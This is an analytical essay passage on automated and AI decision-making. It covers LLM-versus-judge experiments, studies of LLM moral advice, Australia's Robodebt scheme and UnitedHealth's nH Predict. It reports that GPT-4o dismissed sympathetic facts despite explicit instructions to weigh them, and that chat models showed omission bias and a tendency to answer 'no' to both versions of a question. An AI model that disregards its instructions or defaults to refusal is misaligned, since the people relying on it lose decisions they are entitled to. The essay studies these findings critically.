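The argument about rules works best against programs like Colossus, whose makers had to write every rule. Developers of a language model instead write a training procedure, and the model learns from examples how people apply a word like "mercy". Its outputs still come from arithmetic, but arithmetic on billions of learned numbers might reproduce moral judgement even though people can't write that judgement down as a list of rules. The argument therefore doesn't rule out using a trained model where the aim is to match what good human judges would decide. The claim that judgement requires moral experience is still an objection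 to such a model, but anyone who makes it has to explain what goes wrong in the decisions of a machine without that experience.

Even a model that matched people perfectly might misjudge what is reasonable. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) describes a long dispute among lawyers about whether "reasonable" means what people do, what a community thinks they ought to do, or a mixture. A model that learns from people's behaviour has good evidence about what people do. If most drivers in a town look at their phones while driving, the model may learn that this is normal, but a court can still call it unreasonable.

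Weizenbaum's argument is also somewhat weaker for language models. A language model has had no childhood, but it has learned from millions of people who wrote about theirs, so it is less alien to human concerns than the computers he knew. It still can't learn from text what people don't write down. Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made a similar point about judges in a 2026 lecture. According to the law school's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he argued that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, and that this story leaves out much of what influences judges.

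The argument from right reasons applies almost unchanged to machines that learn from examples, because such learning doesn't give them concerns of their own. Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes a version of it against these systems in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He argues that even if an AI accurately predicted how a good judge would decide, the prediction would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, while a valid judicial decision has to rest on a rationale.

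How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose an adjuster doesn't care about claimants but always pays them the correct amount on time. The railway worker with the injured back would have little to complain about when he reimburses her $18,000 in medical bills. She might reasonably feel differently if he decides whether to excuse a missed deadline, because she is asking someone to consider her situation and he doesn't. Even then, she might prefer an accurate machine to a caring adjuster who often gets the amount wrong.

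Moor's limit is harder to respect with a trained model than with the software of 1979. When a programmer writes software that puts saving money before speed, others can find and dispute that choice, but a language model can acquire a similar priority from its training without anyone choosing it. An agency that asks the model which of two claimants deserves leniency may therefore be letting it set the agency's values as well as decide the case.

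### Judge AI

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The model had to decide whether to uphold a war crimes conviction in the appeal, which was based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. According to Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, the materials were the facts, the briefs and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion.

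The researchers created four versions of the case by varying whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent (an earlier ruling on the same legal point) and whether the case papers made the defendant sympathetic or unsympathetic. If only the law matters, the outcomes should change with the precedent but not with how sympathetic the defendant seems.

The human judges did close to the opposite. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, detected no effect of precedent in the original experiment, while the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more. According to Bownds (2017), in *Decision-making*, the defendants were fictitious and differed in nationality, biography and attitude, and the precedents were weak. The experiment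 therefore doesn't show that judges would ignore a binding ruling directly on the point.

The sample was also small. If the 45 percent is a difference in percentage points, it amounts to about seven of the roughly sixteen judges who saw each defendant, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 75 points. But a larger experiment, described in *Judges in the Lab*, had similar results. Its 299 judges came from seven countries, including France, India and the United States, and each spent up to 55 minutes on an international criminal appeal. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, and its estimated effect was smaller than that of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant.

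GPT-4o followed precedent strongly, and sympathy did not affect its decisions. Posner and Saran call this formalist, meaning that the model decides by the legal rules alone. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that 91 students at elite American law schools, given the same case, also followed the law rather than sympathy.

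Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. They describe their attempts in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that they had Anthropic's Claude write and then lightly edited. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. None of this worked, as the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

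The summary suggests that this formalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture", which goes further than the evidence. The failed prompts show only that these instructions didn't change the behaviour. The model may have learned it from published opinions or from OpenAI's later training, and another developer could train a model differently. GPT-4o's training data may also have contained descriptions of the 2016 experiment, including the lesson that good judges ignore the defendant's character.

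### Rules, standards and a car accident

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary case from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), in which 61 federal judges decided a fictitious claim after a car accident. The parties came from one state and the accident happened in another, so the judges first had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied.

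Half of this experiment used a rule and half used a standard. A judge in Wyoming had to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, which is a rule because it leaves almost nothing to weigh. A judge in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. This is a standard because the phrase is open to interpretation, like "reasonable", although the parties' shared home state would ordinarily count for a lot. If two Nebraskans crash in Kansas, the Wyoming rule points to Kansas law and the South Dakota standard points to Nebraska law. The experimenters also varied whether the injured person or the defendant was more sympathetic.

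The Ukrainian legal news site sud.ua, in *GPT-5 здобув перемогу над суддями-людьми у юридичному протистоянні* ("GPT-5 defeats human judges in a legal contest"), gives the share of decisions that matched the law for the judges and seven models:

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
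| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Choosing between the two states at random would score about 50 percent. So would always applying the same state's law, as long as each state is the right answer in half of the versions. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout are therefore no evidence that the law influenced the models' answers. They also count against the idea that language models are formalist by nature, since OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the year after GPT-4o. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro came out later in 2025, and their perfect scores do not directly show how models released since then would perform.

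The judges' score of 52 percent is low, but some decisions the researchers counted as errors may have been lawful. A standard gives a judge discretion, and a South Dakota judge who found that Kansas had the stronger connection might have had good reasons. But if discretion explains the result, judges should have followed the law much more often under the Wyoming rule, which gave them no discretion. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that they did.

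A better explanation may be that many judges wanted the injured person to be paid in full. In an earlier version of the study, Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported that many awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Spamann and Klerman (2023) describe some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. This may be humane, but the legislature also made a value choice when it capped damages. A judge who ignores the cap replaces the legislature's judgement with their own, and another judge may award a similar claimant only the capped amount.

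The same study found no evidence that judges in the car accident case favoured the more sympathetic party, although they departed from the law as freely as in the war crimes case. Posner's contrast between formalist machines and sympathetic humans therefore rests mainly on the war crimes case.

### Whether a judge should ignore sympathy

Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength. They argue, in passages that Norton and Rapoport quote, that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. They add that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as students did, so anyone who thinks professionals judge better than students must conclude that professionals also judge better than GPT-4o.

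That inference is weak, because experienced judges can be better than students overall without being better in every way that they differ. Experienced drivers, for example, are safer than learners even though they probably speed more often. Judges may be better at assessing witnesses or managing a trial, and the experiment tested neither.

The facts that swayed the judges were also poor reasons to depart from the law. The judges had to decide whether a conviction was legally sound, which doesn't depend on the defendant's nationality or attitude. *Heart Versus Head* (2015) notes that judges take oaths to put their feelings about litigants aside. If these judges had departed from precedent to avoid an injustice, some of them would probably have said so, but Spamann and Klöhn found that their written reasons never mentioned the defendant's characteristics and discussed precedent and policy instead.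 A higher court can't correct a reason that a judge leaves out, and may not know to look for it.

This also weakens Ebrahimi Afrouzi's contrast between machines and judges, since the judges' published rationales evidently didn't explain the differences between their decisions either. Posner raised the same doubt about models in his lecture, saying it isn't clear that the reasons they give are what motivates their decisions. The objection applies to both judges and models, but it still has some force against a machine. A person can at least be ashamed of a gap between her stated reasons and her real ones and try to close it, and a court can question her about it.

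Judges sometimes have to consider facts that arouse sympathy, because the law makes personal circumstances relevant. One set of experiments on judges therefore tested rulings of law, where the litigant's character should make no difference, rather than sentencing. The researchers explained on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that a judge must consider a defendant's background when choosing a sentence, which will inevitably create sympathy or antipathy. Claims involve both kinds of decision. Whether the railway worker sued in time is a question of law, but how much her injury has harmed her, and whether to pay her early because her family is short of money, depend on the same facts that make people feel sorry for her.

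So GPT-4o's indifference to sympathetic facts was a merit in the appeal that Posner and Saran gave it, and their main experiment doesn't show whether it would weigh hardship properly when the law required it. The failed prompts are more worrying, because an agency that instructs a model to take hardship into account needs it to comply, and GPT-4o explained away the sympathetic facts even when instructed to consider them.

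When the law compels a bad result, Norton says she will "hold my nose and do it", but she may add a footnote explaining that higher authority binds her, or urge the appeal court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers early that they might get a ruling they will regret, to encourage them to settle. A model could easily draft such a footnote, but it is doubtful that anyone in the appeal court would treat it as a judge's protest.

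One study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), tests models on criminal sentencing, where the decision maker has discretion. Every model deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges, because whoever is closer to the average should be closer to any plausible correct sentence.

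A sentence can be close to the judges' average and still be far from the right one. Suppose three judges choose two, four and nine years, and a model chooses five and a half. The judges' average is five, so the model is half a year from it and every judge is at least a year from it. But if the right sentence is three years, two of the judges are off by only a year and the model is off by two and a half. The finding is useful evidence that models avoid extreme sentences, but a comparison with the average can't reveal an error that most judges share.

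### Moral advice compared with a newspaper ethicist's

Researchers can measure a model's legal judgements against the law, but they have mostly tested its moral advice by asking people what they think of it. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, ran two such studies with Americans. In the first, 501 people rated explanations of moral judgements, some written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and some by a representative sample of Americans. They rated the model's explanations higher.

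The second study compared a stronger model, GPT-4o, with a stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Appiah answers readers' questions in "The Ethicist", a New York Times column. GPT-4o wrote its own advice on 50 dilemmas from the column, and 900 people rated both sets of advice. On average, they rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

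This is an impressive result for GPT-4o, and it is evidence against the view that a machine's moral advice is bound to sound hollow. The study comes closer to Moor's preferred test than counting agreements would, because people assessed the reasoning as well as the verdict. But it measures perceived expertise. Readers may prefer advice that is clear, warm and close to what they already believed, and a columnist who tells someone an unwelcome truth could be rated lower for it. A harder test would be to have several moral philosophers look for mistakes in both sets of answers without knowing who wrote which.

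If people find GPT-4o's reasons better than a professional ethicist's, they may also think highly of its reasons for refusing a claim, even when the refusal is wrong. Claimants who find a refusal letter thoughtful are less likely to appeal.

### A preference for inaction and for "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied the advice models give rather than how people rate it. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. In their first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set a person's own interest against the common good. In other dilemmas, breaking a moral rule could do more good overall.

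On the second kind of dilemma, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would turn out no worse. People have this bias too, but the models usually endorsed inaction.

The second study, with 474 people, separated this bias from a simpler one, a tendency to answer "no". The researchers worded the same dilemma in two ways, so that "yes" meant acting in one version and not acting in the other. Someone with a steady view should change their answer when the wording changes. People mostly did, but most of the models tended to answer "no" to both versions, so their advice depended on the wording. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

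A benefit agency could change how many people lose their payments by the way it words a question to a model, without noticing the effect. In an invented example, the agency has 1,000 files in which a claimant may no longer qualify. If it asks of each one, "Should we stop the payments?" and the model answers "yes" to 300, 300 people lose their benefit. If it asks instead, "Should we continue the payments?" and the model answers "yes" to 500, the other 500 lose it, 200 more than under the first wording.

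Omission bias would affect claimants unevenly, because doing nothing continues payments to people who already receive a benefit but leaves new applicants without one. Cheung and colleagues tested language models on moral dilemmas rather than claims files, so their results give an agency reason to test its own system but don't show that any agency's system has this bias.

In their last study, they compared versions of a model with and without the training that turns it into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases. If so, the biases come from developers' choices, and developers could remove them. The biases would also clearly be unintended, since nobody sets out to build a chatbot that answers "no" to both a question and its opposite. All of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may not have these biases or may have others.

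### Wording, choice of model and newer systems

Models' answers to legal questions also change with the wording. The law professor Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to ChatGPT, each rephrased 2,000 times, and got differing answers to every one. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* concluded that models fail as stand-ins for an ordinary reader because of "inherently random and arbitrary choices within their design". *Against AI Jurisprudence*, by Pruss and Allen, likewise rejects the idea that judges could make their rulings more objective by asking a model what a legal text means. A judge can rephrase the question until she gets the answer she wants, so her own preferences can still shape the ruling and may be harder to see.

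The choice of model can matter as well as the choice of words. Lawyers have argued for over a century about whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or an option to perform or pay damages. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner argues that this debate now extends to AI models, because they differ and choosing one has become an exercise of legal judgement. Rizner works for Filevine, a company that sells legal software, but his conclusion seems right. A company that switched models to save money could be changing its position in the debate, probably without knowing that the debate exists.

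The car accident case had a correct answer under the law, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave it every time. But whether to break a contract is partly a moral question, so a model that always gave the same answer would only show that it has a fixed view.

Some of the newest systems give no reasons. *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, 2026) describes "decision models", which output a choice and a probability instead of words and can cost a small fraction of what a language model does. Landes tested Jev, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and twelve models that he ran on his own computer on 5,240 setups of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five. Speed and price would make decision models attractive to an insurer with millions of claims. But a reviewer who gets "deny, 83 percent" can't check the reasoning, and any explanation in the letter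 to the claimant would have to come from somewhere else.

A better test of moral competence would have to examine when answers change. A tester could apply the roadmap by Haas and colleagues to a claims system using pairs of files. Some pairs would differ only in something irrelevant, such as the claimant's surname, the order of the documents or whether "yes" means pay or refuse. Others would differ in something that matters, as with the railway worker's disabled son. The tester would record how often the decision changes in each group. Both figures are necessary because a system that refuses every claim would get a perfect score on the irrelevant differences, but its decision wouldn't change when the difference matters either.

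Judge AI comes close to this design. On the legal question, GPT-4o did better than the judges because its decisions changed with the precedent and not with the defendant. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested failed to ignore irrelevant differences, often reversing their advice when the wording changed. Neither experiment used real claims or a model released in 2026. To test its own system, an insurer or agency would have to build the pairs from its own files, with people deciding beforehand which differences should count.

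## Robodebt: benefit debts raised without a person checking

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government system known as Robodebt raised debts against hundreds of thousands of people. Its central step was a fixed rule, simpler than anything in Colossus, that spread a person's income evenly over a period. It used no machine learning. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, officially calls the scheme the Income Compliance Program.

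In 2022 a new government set up a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a public inquiry with powers to demand evidence. She reported in July 2023. A law blog's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces her overview of how the scheme worked and why it lasted so long.

### A year's income spread over fortnights

Australia works out benefits each fortnight so that people get help when they have little or no income. Recipients reported their earnings for each fortnight, while employers reported wages to the tax office and could give a single figure for the whole year. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits at the time, compared the two by computer. If they didn't match, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online.

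If she didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. If the average was high enough to have reduced her benefit in any fortnight, the system treated her as overpaid and raised a debt.

Suppose a shop worker earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, or A$2,000 in each, then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The real benefit rules are more complicated, but assume that the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. Averaging puts A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, so for each fortnight on benefit the system calculates an overpayment of:

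0.50 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,525, and the scheme could add a 10 percent penalty of A$552.50. She owes nothing.

If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the same rule would have assigned A$2,000 of income to each of the first 13 fortnights, when she wasn't claiming, and produced no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year.

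Exact dates wouldn't have helped people with irregular work. Suppose the full benefit is A$500 and a casual worker earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next. She is entitled to nothing for the first and A$500 for the second. Averaging her earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce her calculated entitlement to A$75 for each, so she would be told to repay A$350. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many benefit recipients don't, as Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Students are especially unlikely to have steady earnings, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

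### The checks that staff used to make

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but it had treated a mismatch as a reason to look at a file. Staff sometimes averaged income too, though only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched her real earnings. Holmes's overview describes what changed:

| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
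|---|---|---|
| Number | About 20,000 files a year, chosen for the largest mismatches and the likeliest overpayments | 20,000 notices a week from September 2016 |
| First step | An officer read the file and contacted the recipient | A letter sent the recipient to a website |
| If that didn't settle it | The officer required the employer to give detailed pay records | The system averaged the employer's total |
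| Period | One year at a time | Several years, going back about five |

An officer following the old procedure would probably have cleared the shop worker with one phone call. If she hadn't answered, her employer's payroll records would have shown that her wages stopped before her benefit began.

### The shifted burden of proof

Whoever claims that a debt exists normally has to prove it, but Robodebt required recipients to disprove it, often with payslips from years earlier. The department had said on its website that people needed to keep them for only six months, and some employers had since gone out of business. Staff designing the letters left out the compliance division's phone number to push people towards the website and save money.

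Many recipients never saw a letter, because the department used old addresses and online accounts that people had stopped checking. In trials in 2015, only about 40 percent of people made contact. Because the system treated silence as proof of a debt, a low response rate could produce many false debts. Suppose averaging implies a debt for 1,000 people, only 300 of whom were overpaid, and 40 percent of each group respond. Even if everyone who responds and owes nothing can prove it, the system still raises debts against the 600 people who don't respond, 420 of whom owe nothing.

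Responding could also produce a false debt. If the shop worker logged on and truthfully confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, the system would average the figure without warning her. According to the department's figures, by 27 January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had gone through the online version, 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, which made it very hard to find the mistake.

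### One mistake, repeated

When a caseworker wrongly averages someone's income, the mistake harms one person, and a colleague may handle the next file correctly, but software repeats the mistake in every file where the rule applies. Robodebt's errors were consistent, as they are when an insurer sets Colossus to value claims too low, and this consistency made the separate errors look like a policy working as intended.

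The department went from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week without properly evaluating its trials. By January 2017 newspapers were full of demonstrably wrong debts, and Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. It carried on. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so about four in five came after the faults were public. (A review didn't always end in a debt.)

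The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first court settlement, said Robodebt had caused financial hardship and anxiety, and that many people felt shame at the label "welfare cheats", as The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reported. Holmes heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

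### Legal warnings and responsibility

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that the law required benefits to be calculated from actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might not comply. Ministers received a briefing in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. By March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and included a false statement that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

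In 2017 another of the department's lawyers advised, without citing any statute or court case, that it could use averaging "as a last resort". The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was examining the scheme at the time. Officials gave him the 2017 advice first, then the 2014 advice with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. His report that April accepted the scheme's rules, and ministers cited it for years as proof that Robodebt was legal.

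An outside law firm, Clayton Utz, reached the opposite conclusion in a draft dated August 2018, but the department never had it finalized. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that an average couldn't establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady over exactly the same period. The Federal Court made a similar declaration that November, when the government settled a case brought by a recipient, Amato. The minister announced that the government would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

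In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson of the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found that the other four had not acted corruptly. They included Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services until 2017. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because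 it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

A finding that someone was not corrupt doesn't mean they did their job well. Officials knew about the legal problem from the start, so Robodebt is a poor example of a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

### The settlements of 2021 and 2025

Recipients sued as a group in November 2019, and the government settled a year later, on the day the trial was due to begin. The settlement paid about A$112 million on top of the refunds. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the recipients' lawyers appealed in September 2024 to reopen the case. According to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), the applicants no longer believed the first settlement was fair and reasonable.

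In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Legal and administrative costs could bring the total to A$548.5 million. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, said this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Justice Jonathan Beach (2026) approved the settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the compensation will go to about 125,000 people. That is an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who want an individual assessment will probably wait until at least mid-2028.

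### Whether a caseworker would have helped

Some people argue that the fault lay with officials rather than automation, because the software divided correctly and officials chose to treat the result as evidence of a debt. Nataliya Ilyushina, a research fellow, makes a version of this argument in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, saying "it is not the machine that failed" but people's judgement of what the machine could do. On this view, a caseworker told to average the shop worker's income would have sent her the same A$5,525 bill.

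In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme. Staff handled the cases, but they followed the same rule about evidence as the automated version and relied on the tax data to raise a debt when the person didn't respond.

Holmes nevertheless concluded that removing the human element from Robodebt was "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The two views are compatible, because the policy made the debts wrong and automation made it cheap to raise so many. The original plan was for 866,857 reviews, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year. Requiring pay records before a debt was raised would therefore have made the scheme prohibitively expensive, while requiring somebody to click "approve" would hardly have slowed it down.

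The old manual checks would have caught most factual errors. An officer with the pay records could see that wages came from months when the person wasn't claiming. She could also notice that the system had counted the same wages twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, or that a letter had gone to an old address. She would have had more trouble if the employer had closed and nobody had kept records, and would have needed a rule that people don't owe a debt nobody can prove.

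Checking individual debts was much less likely to stop the policy itself, because a check on one case protects other people only if somebody has the duty and the power to change the rule. In a number of cases, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. It didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them.

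A Services Australia representative later told a parliamentary inquiry that references to AI were inappropriate because "humans were involved" in the scheme, both staff and customers, according to ZDNet's *Services Australia defends use of Excel in rectifying robo debt errors*. Robodebt wasn't AI in the current sense, but counting customers as a safeguard leaves the checking to the people with the least access to the records.

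### Later reforms

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under the framework, people would have a clear way to seek a review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The report also proposed a body to audit such systems for fairness and bias. The government accepted the recommendations at least in principle. An article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tin Tức, *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* ("Concern over risks when AI takes part in administrative decisions"), reported in November 2026 that the government had finished consulting the public in January 2025 but still hadn't said when it would publish a draft. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September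 2026 that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions and explain them.

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney argues that the reforms under way protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. A government that wants large savings from benefit recipients can still write a harsh rule and explain it clearly.

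A newer Australian system, the Integrated Assessment Tool, sets the level of funding for older people's care at home from information that a human assessor enters, but the assessor can't change the result even if she thinks it is clinically wrong. In October 2026 the Ombudsman called the algorithm unfair and said it lacked proper human oversight, according to UA.News' *Омбудсман Австралії назвав алгоритм оцінки догляду за літніми несправедливим* ("Australia's ombudsman calls aged-care assessment algorithm unfair"). Since July, assessors have been able to refer results they think are clinically wrong to the health department, but the Ombudsman doubted that this was enough and wanted the law to let assessors correct such results themselves.

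## nH Predict and PxDx: insurance denials signed by doctors

Australia's aged-care assessors feed information to an algorithm and can't change its result. American health insurers, by contrast, say that software may help but only a doctor can deny care. Patients dispute this in two lawsuits. In one, they accuse UnitedHealth of letting a program called nH Predict decide when their nursing care should end. In the other, they accuse Cigna of having its doctors sign denials in batches, too fast to have read the files.

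The UnitedHealth case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter by a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023. At the time, Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the class could include thousands of people in 21 states.

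### What nH Predict estimates

The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and older. Under Medicare Advantage, a private insurer provides the benefits for a fixed payment per member, so it saves money whenever a member uses less care. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay, called "post-acute" care, for UnitedHealth and other insurers.

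UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in February, describes how the company uses nH Predict. The program draws on the records of past patients to estimate how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much therapy they will need there and how much function they will regain. It also estimates their risk of returning to hospital and how much help they will need after discharge, and lists where similar patients went next.

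About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, use the estimates to plan discharges with patients and facilities, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. They also use the estimates to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. On a review date, the coordinator collects the facility's records, then either authorizes a longer stay or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. Only medical directors can deny care, and according to the filing they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

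Those criteria call for an evaluative judgement. Medicare pays for a nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and if, "as a practical matter", she can get it only as an inpatient in such a facility. Outpatient therapy may be practical for a man whose wife can drive him there but impossible for a widow who lives on the third floor. An estimate of how long similar patients stayed doesn't establish what is practical for a particular patient. It may not even show how long those patients needed to stay, since some of them probably left when their insurer stopped paying.

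### How a review date can affect a denial

Even if medical directors never look at its estimates, nH Predict could influence denials through the timing of reviews, because a doctor can end coverage only when somebody refers the case. Suppose a patient who still needs care has a 5 percent chance of wrongly losing her coverage at each review. Her chance of losing it too early is about 19 percent over four reviews (1 − 0.95⁴) and about 51 percent over fourteen. The program could also protect some patients, since a coordinator who sees a long estimate has a reason to postpone the first review.

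This makes individual cases hard to interpret. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. The program projected 16.6 days of care, and according to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day. That fits both the plaintiffs' theory that the estimate ended the coverage and the company's account, in which the estimate would have helped to set the review date and a doctor would then have decided for himself. More cases like this would not settle which account is right. It would be more informative to know whether doctors denied care more often on the projected day than on other days, for patients in similar condition.

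Coordinators may also have had a reason to hold patients' stays to the estimates. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. The Senate report cites similar reporting by the health news outlet STAT.

Under a 1 percent target, a coordinator with 100 patients and an average estimate of 17 days would have a combined margin of 17 days. One patient who needed 25 extra days would exceed it, and others would have to leave earlier than estimated to compensate. If the estimates were right on average but individual stays typically differed from them by ten days, the coordinator's average would land within 1 percent by chance only about one time in seven. Otherwise she could meet the target only by influencing how long people stayed, which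 she could do by reviewing their cases sooner or referring more of them. This would be hard to reconcile with UnitedHealth's statement that coordinators set the schedule by clinical judgement. Even if the medical director judged every case honestly, the estimate would have helped determine which cases reached him.

### The rise in denials from 2019 to 2022

The subcommittee's majority staff, under Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote the Senate report, so it comes from one side of a political dispute, but its figures come from the insurers. In 2019, UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 percent of requests for prior authorization of post-acute care. The rate rose to 10.9 percent in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, it rose from 1.4 percent in 2019 to 12.6 percent in 2022. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all kinds of care hardly changed, at 7.3 percent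 in 2019 and 7.6 percent in 2022.

These figures count decisions about whether a patient may enter a facility, though they are often treated as evidence about nH Predict. Lokken was already in a facility, and his case concerns when the insurer stops paying. The February filing says that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests that they used it before then. A January 2022 presentation about naviHealth supports this, because it describes a coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital, "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". The program may therefore have contributed to the denials in 2022, but the rates can't show how much.

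The timing is also inconclusive. According to the Senate report, 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed nursing-facility requests for UnitedHealthcare, but the company says naviHealth's work began in July 2019. Both could be right if naviHealth started with some services and took over the rest in 2021, when, according to an internal agenda, post-acute care would be moving to naviHealth.

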